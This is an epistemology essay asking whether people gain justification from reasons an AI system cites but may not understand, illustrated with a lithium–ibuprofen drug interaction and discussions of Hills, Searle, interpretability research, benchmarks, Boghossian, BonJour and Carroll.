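# Accepting justifications from an AI system that does not understand them

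## The question and the argument behind the worry

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions and usually give reasons for their answers. Philosophers disagree about whether such a program understands the reasons it gives. This matters to anyone who relies on the answers, because people ordinarily take a good explanation as evidence that whoever gives it knows the subject. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) warns that if a system can produce a compelling explanation without the competence that usually goes with one, the features people use to judge trustworthiness may mislead them. The worry raises a more exact question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. If an AI system does not understand the reasons it gives, does a person who accepts them make a mistake?

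Suppose a woman who takes lithium for bipolar disorder has a headache and asks an AI system whether she can take ibuprofen. The system answers that she shouldn't, because ibuprofen makes the kidneys remove lithium more slowly, which raises its level in her blood.

The pharmacology is correct. The label for ibuprofen tablets in the database of the FDA, the US medicines regulator, describes a study of eleven healthy volunteers who took ibuprofen with lithium. Their lowest lithium concentration rose by 15% on average, and their kidneys' clearance of lithium fell by 19%. Rijavec and Večerić-Haler (2026) explain the mechanism in *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder*. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a class of painkillers that reduce the kidneys' production of substances called prostaglandins. The small arteries that feed the kidneys' filters then narrow, so the kidneys filter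 less and less lithium leaves the body. Even a modest rise can matter because the treatment range is close to toxic levels. Maintenance treatment in adults usually aims for 0.60 to 0.80 millimoles per litre, and symptoms of poisoning typically appear above 1.5, though long-term users can show them at lower levels. One analysis covered by the review *Towards a Safe and Effective Lithium Therapeutic Range for Older Adults* linked NSAIDs to an average rise of 0.121 millimoles per litre.

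The flat "no" is a little stricter than some official advice. The American label calls for careful observation of patients who take both drugs. In Britain, the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* lists ibuprofen among the drugs that can change lithium levels and refers patients to a doctor or pharmacist. YoungMinds, a British mental health charity, however, tells its readers not to take ibuprofen with lithium. The example is useful because the answer is sensible and the reason is true, so any problem with accepting the answer cannot be due to a factual error by the system.

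Suppose three women receive this same answer. Ruth accepts it and can repeat the reason word for word to her husband, but she could not say whether naproxen, another NSAID, raises the same problem, or why a day of vomiting might also be dangerous for her. Nadia understands that a drug which leaves the body through the kidneys will build up when the kidneys clear less of it, and she works out for herself that anything else that reduces this clearance calls for the same caution. Carol checks the NHS page, finds ibuprofen on the list, and relies on that.

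### Justification, and two ways of having it

All three women end up with the same true belief, and an epistemologist wants to know whether each is justified in holding it. Justification here means whatever makes a belief reasonable from the standpoint of getting at the truth, which excludes practical motives. Ruth has a good practical reason to leave the ibuprofen in the cupboard even if she suspects that the system is wrong half the time, since a headache is far less serious than lithium poisoning. But that reason is not evidence that ibuprofen raises lithium levels. Being right is not enough for justification either, because Ruth could have reached the same true belief by tossing a coin, with nothing to support it.

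Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists look for reasons the believer can find by reflection, while externalists allow justification to depend on facts the believer may not know. According to reliabilism, the best-known externalist theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. If the system is right about most drug interactions, a reliabilist may therefore consider Ruth's belief justified even though she has never thought about the system's record. An internalist will ask what reasons she could give for her belief.

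Separately from that dispute, philosophers distinguish propositional justification from doxastic justification. Suppose Carol has read the NHS page and remembers it, but believes that ibuprofen is dangerous for her only because a horoscope warned her against white tablets. She has propositional justification for the claim, because good reasons for it are available to her. She lacks doxastic justification, which requires her to believe the claim because of those reasons. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reason someone holds it "basing", and Carol bases her belief on the horoscope.

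An AI system might give a good reason for an answer that it would have given anyway, through a process in which the reason played no part. A hearer might also read a good reason that isn't available to her in the way that matters, or that isn't what moves her to accept the answer. Ruth raises both doubts about the hearer.

### What a cited reason might support

The clause about the kidneys could lend support to any of three things, and it is easy to slide between them.

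The proposition itself is that a patient on lithium should avoid ibuprofen. The fact about the kidneys supports it no matter who mentions that fact, or whether anyone does. The results from the eleven volunteers are just as strong as evidence when a program that doesn't understand medicine repeats them.

One can also ask about the system's output, meaning the claim as the system makes it on a particular occasion. Suppose a pharmacist warns a customer who takes lithium against ibuprofen because she knows how the kidneys handle lithium, and an actor speaks the same line in a hospital drama. The proposition has the same support in both cases, but only the pharmacist's claim is based on that support. When a person gives an answer, one can ask whether the belief behind it has doxastic justification. Philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs, so it is safer to ask whether a system's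 output is based on the cited reason in any comparable way.

There is also the belief of the hearer, who has to decide whether to accept the answer. Ruth's belief about her own headache tablets is separate from the output that prompted it, and one can be better supported than the other. Nadia's belief might have good support from the kidney mechanism even if the system's output has none. This report uses "justificatory credit" to mean the support that cited reasons lend to accepting the answer they come with. Each of the three women has to decide in practice how much of it to extend.

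Someone who says that an AI's reasons are "worthless" could be making a claim about the proposition, the output or the hearer. The claim about the proposition is plainly wrong in the lithium case, while the claim about the output is much more plausible. But people usually want to draw a conclusion about the hearer, and they need an argument to get there from the claim about the output.

### The main argument

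In five steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system does not grasp the reasons it cites.
2. Citing a reason that one does not grasp gives one's claim no justification.
3. So the system's claim gets no justification from the reasons it cites.
4. A hearer who takes the claim on the system's word cannot gain justification that the system lacks.
5. So such a hearer gains no justification from the cited reasons.

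Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject step 1, 2 or 4.

In step 1, grasping a reason means seeing what the reason means and how it supports the conclusion, which one shows by being able to use it. Theories differ on how much this requires. Ruth's inability to apply the kidney reason to naproxen suggests that she does not grasp it. According to step 1, the system is in the same position, however much better its prose is.

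The idea behind step 2 is easiest to see in mathematics. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, holds that one cannot justify the existence of transfinite numbers, the numbers that measure infinite collections, "unless one understands the proof". A student who copies the proof from the blackboard without understanding any of it has cited something that establishes the theorem, but on this view copying it does not make her any more justified in believing the theorem.

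Step 4 assumes that a speaker cannot pass on support she does not have to someone who takes her word. It is closely related to the transmission principle, the claim that a hearer can know something on a speaker's word alone only if the speaker knows it. The conclusion follows only if step 4 holds for each source of support separately, because the system's claim might have some other support, perhaps from the reliability of the process that produced it. The argument therefore requires that if the kidney reason gives the system's claim no support, Ruth cannot gain that reason's support by trusting the system.

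This makes the conclusion narrower than it may sound. Step 5 implies only that the "because" adds no support to Ruth's belief. The belief may still be true, and she may still be reasonable to hold it, perhaps because the system has a long record of correct answers about drug interactions. But if the argument is right, reading the sentence about her kidneys leaves her no better placed than reading a bare "no" would have, and any extra confidence she takes from it is a mistake.

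Published positions address different steps of the argument. Hila accepts roughly the first three, holding that language models have no access to the reasons that make their outputs well founded, and so can only transmit, more or less reliably, what people have already justified. Hila still grants that a reliable system offers reliabilist justification. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, come close to step 5 by a different argument. They argue that a machine cannot be responsible for its claims, so its "assertions" give no reason for belief unless a human being vouches for them, although a person may draw inferences from the machine's observed reliability. Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, rejects the idea behind step 4 by imagining a diagnostic system that has no beliefs and yet gives doctors knowledge of what is wrong with a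 patient. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that the outputs have any literal meaning, which is more than step 1 requires, but still hold that people can use them to acquire true beliefs "and even knowledge". This does not contradict step 5, because a person might learn from an output without learning anything from the reasons in it, but it does show that someone can have a very low view of the system and still think its users can gain knowledge from it.

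### Whom the argument covers

The argument applies only to a hearer who takes the system's word, as Ruth clearly does. People commonly use chatbots this way. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people already treat what AI systems output about facts, analysis and reasoning as testimony, meaning that they believe something because they were told it. According to the paper, the same people refuse to treat a system's statements about its inner states as testimony.

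Nadia and Carol have other grounds for their beliefs. Nadia can base hers on the kidney reason itself, because she sees how it bears on the answer. Carol bases hers on the NHS, and the system did little more than prompt her to look there. Another hearer might reason about the system instead of about kidneys, and infer that a program that comes up with the right sort of mechanism has probably come up with the right answer too. Step 4 concerns what a hearer can gain by taking the system's word, so it does not apply to beliefs formed in any of these ways.

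A person can take more than one of these roles, even when judging a single answer. Nadia can see that lithium will build up if ibuprofen slows the kidneys, but she cannot tell by reasoning alone that ibuprofen does slow them. If she has only the system's word for that, she is in Ruth's position on that point. Carol's check is also incomplete. The NHS page confirms that ibuprofen can change lithium levels, but its entry on ibuprofen does not mention the kidneys, so she has found support for the system's caution but not yet for the reason it gave.

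## What it takes to grasp a reason, and whether AI systems do

According to step 1 of the main argument, the system does not grasp the reasons it cites. People can fail to grasp a reason in more than one way. Someone with little English may not know what the sentence about the kidneys means. Another reader may understand every word but not see why the sentence counts against taking a headache tablet, perhaps because she doesn't know how narrow lithium's safe range is. Once she sees why it does, she grasps the reason in the sense that matters for step 1.

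Understanding why a conclusion is true can take more than seeing how a reason supports it. Carol sees how a warning from the NHS supports not taking the ibuprofen, but the warning doesn't mention the kidneys, so she grasps her reason for believing the conclusion without understanding why it is true. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) gives the similar case of a person who knows a physics formula but not why it contains one constant rather than another. The two are more closely connected for Ruth and Nadia, because the reason the system gave them is itself an explanation. To see how it supports the answer, they have to see how one event in the body leads to the next. Philosophical work on "understanding why" is therefore a good source of tests for step 1, although a system could grasp a reason well enough to use it without full understanding.

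### Hills's six abilities

The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills gave an influential list of such tests in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She wanted to explain what a person lacks if she believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend told her so. Nothing in the list is peculiar to ethics, though, and Hills later applied the same idea to understanding in general. On her account, someone who understands why a conclusion holds has six abilities, which in the lithium case come to this:

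1. She can follow another person's explanation of why a patient on lithium should avoid ibuprofen.
2. She can explain it in her own words. Nadia might compare her body to a bath with the tap running and the drain half blocked, while Ruth has only the system's sentence.
3. If she learns that ibuprofen slows the removal of lithium, she can conclude for herself that she should avoid it.
4. She can draw the right conclusion from a similar but different reason. If a drug made the kidneys remove lithium faster, she would worry that her treatment might stop working, and no longer about poisoning.
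5. Given only the advice to avoid ibuprofen, she can supply the reason for it.
6. Given a similar piece of advice, she can supply the reason for that. Suppose a doctor wants to recheck the lithium level of a patient who has just stopped taking an anti-inflammatory every day. She can explain that the kidneys will now clear more lithium, so the level may fall.

Ruth can manage the fifth from memory alone. The fourth and sixth are harder to fake because the case has changed, so the sentence she remembers no longer fits.

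A good chatbot will probably meet all six of these requests, but that would be weaker evidence of understanding than it would be for Nadia. Ordinary advice for patients on lithium covers naproxen and vomiting, and a model trained on much of what people have written may have been trained on many examples of both. Such a system can answer far more from memory than Ruth can, so a convincing test has to use cases that nobody has written up.

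### The case for denial

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that appropriate speech shows thought back to Descartes. He held that a machine might utter particular words in response to particular stimuli, but could never arrange words to suit the endless variety of situations people respond to. Language models now do something very like what he thought impossible for a machine. Long before these models existed, some philosophers had argued that such a success would not be enough to show thought.

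John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is the classic argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes of the symbols, copies out the symbols the rules prescribe and passes them back. The rules are so good that Chinese speakers think a native speaker wrote the replies, but Searle still doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program does nothing that he isn't doing in the room, so he concluded that running the program can't be enough for it to understand either.

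If someone put the lithium questions to the room in Chinese, it would produce the right answers, including the one about the patient who stops her daily tablets. The Chinese Room passes Hills's tests because Searle designed it to, so good performance by AI systems can't refute him. His argument is weakest where it infers that the whole room doesn't understand Chinese because the man inside doesn't. Critics replied early on that the man is only one part of a larger system, much as a neuron is one part of a brain, and that the system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand any Chinese. His critics think this only moves the larger system into his head, and the debate has been at roughly this point for more than forty years.

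Unlike Searle's thought experiment, the one in Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) predicts an observable failure. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen land taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It manages small talk. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world. Bender and Koller concluded that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

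This argument has held up poorly as a forecast of where language models would fail. The models learn from vastly more text than two islanders could exchange, and they often give usable advice about situations that nobody has described in quite the same words. Many also learn from images, so a claim about learning from form alone only partly applies to them. Bender and Koller could reply that the islander supplies the meaning herself when she reads the advice. But if they allow that the octopus might give good advice about bears without understanding it, their argument no longer predicts anything and has to rely on the same intuition as Searle's.

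More recent denials start from how the models work. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe a model as taking a random walk on a graph. The points on the graph are words or pieces of words, the links carry probabilities the model has learned from text, and an answer is a path through the graph. They compare human judgment with this process at seven stages and find a "fault line" at every one: grounding in perception, parsing situations, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own uncertainty and errors) and values.

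Causal reasoning and metacognition bear most directly on grasping a reason. A model that has learned only correlations among words about kidneys does not grasp how slower removal leads to a higher level. To support this, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite experiments in which models did much worse when they had to reason about unseen or hypothetical causal relationships. And a model that cannot detect when it lacks knowledge will give a reason whether or not it has a good one. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, reach a similar conclusion about explanations. Human texts are full of reasoning, so a model that imitates them produces plausible hypotheses, but in their view it does not check them against reality.

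The claimed fault lines over experience and values could exist even if a model never made a mistake, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues say explicitly that the condition they describe persists when the answers are accurate. The claim about causes is easier to refute and more useful, because it implies that models should fail on particular tasks.

### Judging one task at a time

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, reject the demand for a single verdict on AI systems as a class. They consider a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis. Telling her that language models never understand anything doesn't help her distinguish good diagnoses from bad ones. Nor does describing the model as a generator of probable words, because that description applies equally to an accurate diagnosis and a ludicrous one. She needs to know whether the process that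 produced this diagnosis follows the structure of the disease.

Researchers can sometimes look inside a model to find out whether it relies on more than word association. Queloz and Beckmann describe work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and relatively small model from Anthropic. Lindsey's group gave it the case of a woman thirty weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model chose visual disturbances, as a doctor might. Its internal links from the words of the case to the answer ran through a representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. If the model had relied on word association alone, those links should have run straight to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the model chose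 decreased appetite instead, which fits a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system.

The experiment covers one answer, and the method reconstructs the model's workings only approximately. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have only surface associations to work with. Representations of preeclampsia and the rival diagnosis were active at the same time, so the model had at least the representations it would need to compare the two explanations.

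But the same line of research doesn't support the claim that models simply do understand. Queloz and Beckmann call the models "polyphonic" because many mechanisms of uneven quality work in parallel on each answer, and a crude one can override a sound one. In one experiment they report, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem by ending the third line with "soft", although the first line ended in "out". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said that they don't.

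Hills's list works well for people partly because those who have one of the six abilities tend to have the others. If a woman can explain the kidney mechanism in her own words, she can nearly always apply it to naproxen too, so a pharmacist who hears her explanation needn't test her further. A language model may have some of the abilities without the others, so someone has to check each one separately. The model may also describe a good method that differs from the one it used, so whether its stated reasons are its real ones is a separate problem.

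Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal mechanisms that reflect how the parts of the subject matter relate to each other, that the case has correctly activated, and that control the answer. On their account, the depth of this understanding depends on how accurate and general the mechanisms are. Its hold depends on how reliably the mechanisms govern what the model does, so a model can have a deep understanding with a weak hold.

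This wouldn't persuade Searle, who could regard the preeclampsia representation as one more symbol in the rulebook. Queloz and Beckmann also build reliability into their definition of soundness, so their "understanding" partly means whatever makes an output worth trusting. They acknowledge that they are re-engineering the concept. A doctor may want exactly that concept, but it doesn't refute people who mean something else by the word. The proposal is also hard to apply, because most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones people now consult, and Ruth can't inspect any of them.

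### Grading debates

For now, researchers mostly have to judge by behaviour. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) asked models to assess arguments directly. They collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a chatbot and the rest between two chatbots. Five professional annotators scored the transcripts on questions such as whether a debater had given reasons for a thesis, whether the reasons were relevant and whether they made the conclusion more likely. The annotators' average agreement on the argument scores was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

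Four models then judged the debates with the same rubric. Their agreement with the humans ranged from 0.0, for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 on several criteria, to 0.6, for GPT-4o on whether the reasons were consistent and relevant. On average, the models picked the debater they had given the most points as the winner only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the human annotators. Yet listeners who heard recordings of the chatbots' debates without knowing that an AI was involved changed their position 62% of the time. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that language models can persuade people without understanding the dialogue.

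Newer models have since overtaken the graders, which were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1. Using newer models would not fix a second problem, which is that the study assumes a model shows its understanding of the rules of argument by labelling transcripts correctly. To match the five annotators, a grader must also know where they draw the line between a fairly convincing argument and a very convincing one. The annotators had a trial round, and their comments went into the rubric. Even their agreement with each other dropped to 0.41 on the question of who had won, which does not imply that they had failed to follow the debates.

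To avoid bias, de Wynter and Yuan used different models for grading and for debating, so they never observed the same system arguing well and then failing to follow its own argument. The criterion closest to step 1 is whether the reasons make the conclusion more likely. Phi-3.5 scored 0.0 on it, and a grader that can't tell whether they do has not grasped those reasons. I take the study as fair evidence that some older models don't grasp reasons and weak evidence about the rest.

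### Research physics and easy questions

Calculations are a cleaner test, since they have right answers and an examiner can choose ones that nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 such problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert in the relevant area could typically solve one in about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could run code, got 49 right with web search and 46 without it. At first it seemed to have made several more mistakes, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and their corrected answers matched the model's. Faulty marking may be a wider problem in this field. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who re-graded other physics tests found broken evaluations there too.

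One of the 50 problems tests something very close to Hills's fourth ability. It concerns a black string, a relative of the black hole, in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper treats the five-dimensional version, and the solver has to work out how the equations change. Two weaker systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Ruth would make the same sort of mistake if she applied the sentence about ibuprofen to a drug that speeds lithium's removal. GPT-6 Astra adapted the equations and got the answer.

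These results should be treated with caution because Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once and graded only the final answers, so a system could have reached a right answer through a bad argument. Some of the specialists had also used AI tools on their own problems, so those problems could have leaked. Chandra and colleagues take the high score without web search as a sign that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. But memorised formulas would not have been enough for the black string, because the solver had to know which parts of the formulas depended on the number of dimensions.

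Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, examined this skill more directly and got more mixed results. They wrote 43 problems about what follows when the conditions of a physical theory change, and marked the steps as well as the outcome. Five models working without outside sources solved between 19% and 74% of the problems. With tools, four of the models completed more, but conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted. The wide range fits Queloz and Beckmann's refusal to give one verdict for all systems. The results also suggest that marking only final answers may overstate a system's command of its reasons.

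The physics results also bear on metacognition. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, a language model cannot refrain from judging, but GPT-6 Astra, working without web search, rejected two problems as impossible to solve. So a system can at least decline to give a solution. It was wrong to decline both times, so this is poor evidence that it knows the limits of its own competence.

Models can also be inconsistent on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But the questions came in families of four close variants, and when models had to succeed consistently across the variants and across repeated tries, those five averaged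 about 86%.

Part of that drop is simple arithmetic, since someone who is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time if the mistakes fall at random. The five models also solved every family at least once, so they apparently had the necessary abilities but did not always use them. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms this looks like a weak hold, though they warn that patchy behaviour can equally come from shallow understanding.

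The exam provides little evidence about whether models grasp reasons, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and only eight of the questions concerned causes and hypothetical situations. Kelly and colleagues also built the families from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores don't show how often a chatbot would slip on a drug interaction. Someone can grasp a reason and still slip occasionally. If Nadia were tired and forgot that vomiting can raise her lithium level, nobody would say that she had never understood about the kidneys. Her lapses are easier to predict than a model's, though, because people know how tiredness affects a person and have no comparable sense of when a model will fail.

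### What is left of step 1

If grasping a reason consists in having abilities like those on Hills's list, then step 1 is false as a general claim about AI systems. The best systems of late 2026 can work out what follows from a reason in a new case, at least in some fields, and in theoretical physics they do it better than almost any person. A particular system may still fail to grasp a particular reason, and a fluent explanation is weaker evidence of grasp from a model than from a person, because a model can explain a reason without being able to apply it. The kidney reason is short and thoroughly documented, so a current system probably can use it in the ways Hills requires, but Ruth has seen only one good sentence and so has little evidence about whether it can.

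Some philosophers think that grasping a reason takes more than abilities. It might also require consciously seeing that one thing follows from another. Or it might require having a point of view, so that the fact about the kidneys is a reason *for* Nadia, a person with beliefs to revise and a body to protect. It can't plausibly require experience of the subject matter, since Nadia has never perceived her kidneys removing lithium and nobody has ever perceived a transfinite number. The disagreements about experience, motivation and values are relevant here. If AI systems have no consciousness and no point of view, step 1 holds on this reading, however well they score in physics. But the main argument then depends on an open question about machine minds, which evidence about how well the systems reason will not settle.

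Anyone who takes this line must also use "grasp" in the same sense in step 2, which says that citing a reason without grasping it gives a claim no justification. The student who copies a proof about transfinite numbers from the blackboard makes step 2 look obvious, but she lacks the abilities, since she couldn't fill a gap in the proof or spot a miscopied line. If she could do both, could prove the neighbouring theorems, and lacked only the conscious experience of seeing the point, it would be much less obvious that the proof gives her claim no support.

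## Whether a reason must be grasped to justify

According to step 2 of the main argument, citing a reason that one does not grasp gives one's claim no justification. This step applies to people as well as machines, so it makes sense to test it on people first, beginning with the student who copies a proof she doesn't understand. Suppose she has learned a shorter one, the first proof in Euclid's *Elements*, which shows that one can build a triangle with three equal sides on any straight line. Call the ends of the line P and Q. Draw a circle centred on P that passes through Q and another centred on Q that passes through P, and call one of the points where they cross R. PR is as long as PQ because both are radii of the first circle. QR is as long as PQ because both are radii of the second. Two lengths that equal a third equal each other, so all three sides are the same length.

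The student recites this proof without a mistake, but she can't say why PR and PQ have the same length. If her teacher swapped two letters so that the proof no longer worked, she would learn the new version and recite it just as confidently.

She may still be justified in believing the theorem, since her teacher and her textbook both told her it was true. But a classmate might have sat through the same lesson and remember the theorem but not the proof. If step 2 is right, she has no better support for the theorem than he does, even though she can recite the proof.

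### Seeing that a reason supports a conclusion

Richard Fumerton defends a principle close to step 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* states it this way: to be justified in believing P on the basis of E, a person must be justified in believing both E and that E makes P probable. It gives the example of someone who predicts that Fred will die soon because the "lifeline" on Fred's palm is short. Even if he measured the line carefully, his prediction is unjustified, because he has no justification for thinking that palm lines have anything to do with how long people live.

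Fumerton's principle may allow that the student is justified, even though she seems similar to the palm reader. It requires justification for believing that E supports P, and she could have that on her teacher's word. In the same way, a patient can be justified by her doctor's word in believing that a high reading on a blood test makes kidney disease likely, although she has no idea why.

Paul Boghossian (2018) gives a more demanding account of inference in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*. He distinguishes an argument, which is a set of propositions, from an inference, which is a movement of thought that somebody makes. He holds that a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it partly for that reason. Philosophers call this the taking condition. When the reasoning is good, an intuition that the conclusion follows supports the taking. For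 the most basic steps, only such an intuition can support it, and Boghossian says explicitly that testimony cannot.

Boghossian's best argument for this uses Fermat's Last Theorem, which, he notes, follows from the Peano axioms, the basic assumptions of arithmetic. Someone who wrote down the axioms and jumped straight to the theorem would not be justified in believing it. The axioms are fine and the theorem follows from them, so the fault must lie in the thinker's relation to the two. The only good explanation Boghossian can find is that she does not appreciate that the theorem follows from the axioms. The student's proof has more lines, but for her each move from one line to the next is a small jump of the same kind.

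Boghossian also describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, then thinks about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second because of what they are about, but he hasn't inferred the second from the first. The student's lines come to her in much the same way, each one reminding her of the next.

Boghossian also denies that machines make inferences in his sense because, he says, people don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning and at best blame whoever designed, built or used them. This reason has little to do with insight. It could apply to a machine that followed Euclid perfectly, so it doesn't support step 2.

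### Norman the clairvoyant

A thought experiment from Laurence BonJour supports step 2 less directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, with no accompanying image or feeling. BonJour thinks that Norman's belief isn't justified, even though a reliable power produced it.

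Norman offers no reason for his belief, so he isn't citing one he fails to grasp. But BonJour's verdict suggests more generally that a fact which makes a belief likely to be true doesn't justify it if the believer has no inkling of that fact. Norman has no inkling that his power is reliable, and the student has no inkling that her proof is valid, apart from what she has heard from others.

Reliabilists have tried several replies. Alvin Goldman, the best-known of them, suggested that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, and that they condemn Norman's belief because clairvoyance resembles other powers on the bad list. Jack Lyons holds that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did. Norman's power sounds more like the result of a recent accident. *Norman and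 Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that the reliabilist replies it discusses all fail, and proposes that Norman's belief loses its justification through "higher-order defeat" (roughly, doubt about where the belief came from). Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, instead contends that BonJour's own arguments rely on a highly questionable idea of responsible belief.

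The dispute is still open, but the student's case doesn't depend on its outcome. Norman's belief is at least sensitive to where the President is, because if the President were in Chicago, a reliable power would normally not have led Norman to believe he was in New York. The student would believe the theorem whether or not the lines she recites were a proof of it. Someone could therefore think that Norman is justified and that the student's recital adds nothing to her justification.

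### The Tortoise's notebook

It is hard to say what seeing the support consists in. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, brought out the difficulty with a few lines from the same proof of Euclid's. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise has Achilles write three statements in a notebook:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
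- B: Two sides of this triangle are both equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. The conversation then goes like this:

1. Achilles says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write this down as C, and accepts it.
2. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but still not Z. Achilles says that if those three are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write that down as D, and accepts it too.
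3. Achilles says that Logic will now force the Tortoise to accept Z, because he has accepted A, B, C and D. The Tortoise asks him to write that down as E, and says that until he has granted E he needn't grant Z.

When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps written down so far, with several million still to come.

The Tortoise accepts every statement that Achilles adds, and each of them is true, but he never draws the conclusion. The usual moral is that drawing a conclusion from premises can't consist of accepting one more premise. This is awkward for Fumerton, because the belief that E makes P probable looks very much like C. If it has to serve as a further premise, the thinker will also need justification for believing that E and C together make P probable, and so on without end. *Fumerton’s Principle of Inferential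 Justification* argues that the principle leads to scepticism about all inference and should be rejected. The paper replaces it with the requirement that E in fact makes P probable, whether or not the thinker has any view about it.

Requiring that the connection exist rules out the palm reader, since palm lines don't predict death. But if its existence were enough, leaping from the Peano axioms to Fermat's Last Theorem would be good reasoning, and the student would be as well placed as her teacher.

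Boghossian once thought the regress could not be stopped, but he now thinks he can stop it in two places. First, a thinker can see that a conclusion follows without making a further inference, because in basic cases it simply strikes her that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be true as well. Second, she can act on what she sees without a further inference. A tennis player, for example, may intend to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right, and this intention guides her stroke without her reasoning from it each time.

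Boghossian only sketches these answers, and anyone who distrusts intuitions will want to know more about how they justify anything. The comparison with tennis is more persuasive. It treats seeing the support as an ability, which is close to Hills's account of understanding as a set of abilities, and the Tortoise could write down any number of statements without acquiring an ability. Carroll's story therefore counts against the idea that grasping a reason means accepting a statement about it. The story does not show that the student can be justified without grasping the proof. If her teacher added a line saying that the lines above establish the theorem, she would learn to recite that too, without seeing how they do.

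### Children and reliable processes

Children are a problem for the view that justification requires reflecting on how one's reasons support one's conclusion. Boghossian gives the example of Jack, who is playing hide and seek with Jill. He sees her bicycle leaning against a tree, thinks that she wouldn't have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that she must be behind another. Jack seems justified, but he may never have thought about whether one thing supports another, and he may be too young to do so.

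Boghossian thinks Jack tacitly takes the bicycle to support his conclusion, as someone who has had a phone for months follows the start-up procedure while thinking about other things. Boghossian points out that children understand the word "so" early, and guesses that they have some notion of one thing following from another by the age of three or four, though he admits he doesn't know the research.

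A better defence is that Jack can use his reason, even though he couldn't explain it. If he learned that the bicycle belonged to Jill's brother, he would presumably check behind the tree after all. The student, by contrast, can recite her reason but can't use it. So Jack is a counterexample to step 2 only if grasping a reason requires reflection.

Reliabilism looks like a more direct threat. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) does not assume that people with justified beliefs can say what justifies them, or even that they have anything one could call a justification. Justification depends instead on how the belief came about. For a belief that comes from other beliefs, he requires that those beliefs be justified and that the process mostly lead to true conclusions when it starts from true beliefs.

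Goldman would not count the student's belief as justified just because her proof is valid and her belief is true. He describes a man called Nelson who believes a very complex mathematical truth as a result of utterly confused reasoning, and he counts Nelson's belief as unjustified. He would have to ask what produced the student's belief. If she believes the theorem because her textbook is trustworthy, the process may well be reliable, but her classmate's belief came from the same process. If she believes it because she trusts any memorised passage with a "therefore" near the end, the process is a bad one. In either case, her ability to recite the proof adds nothing to her justification.

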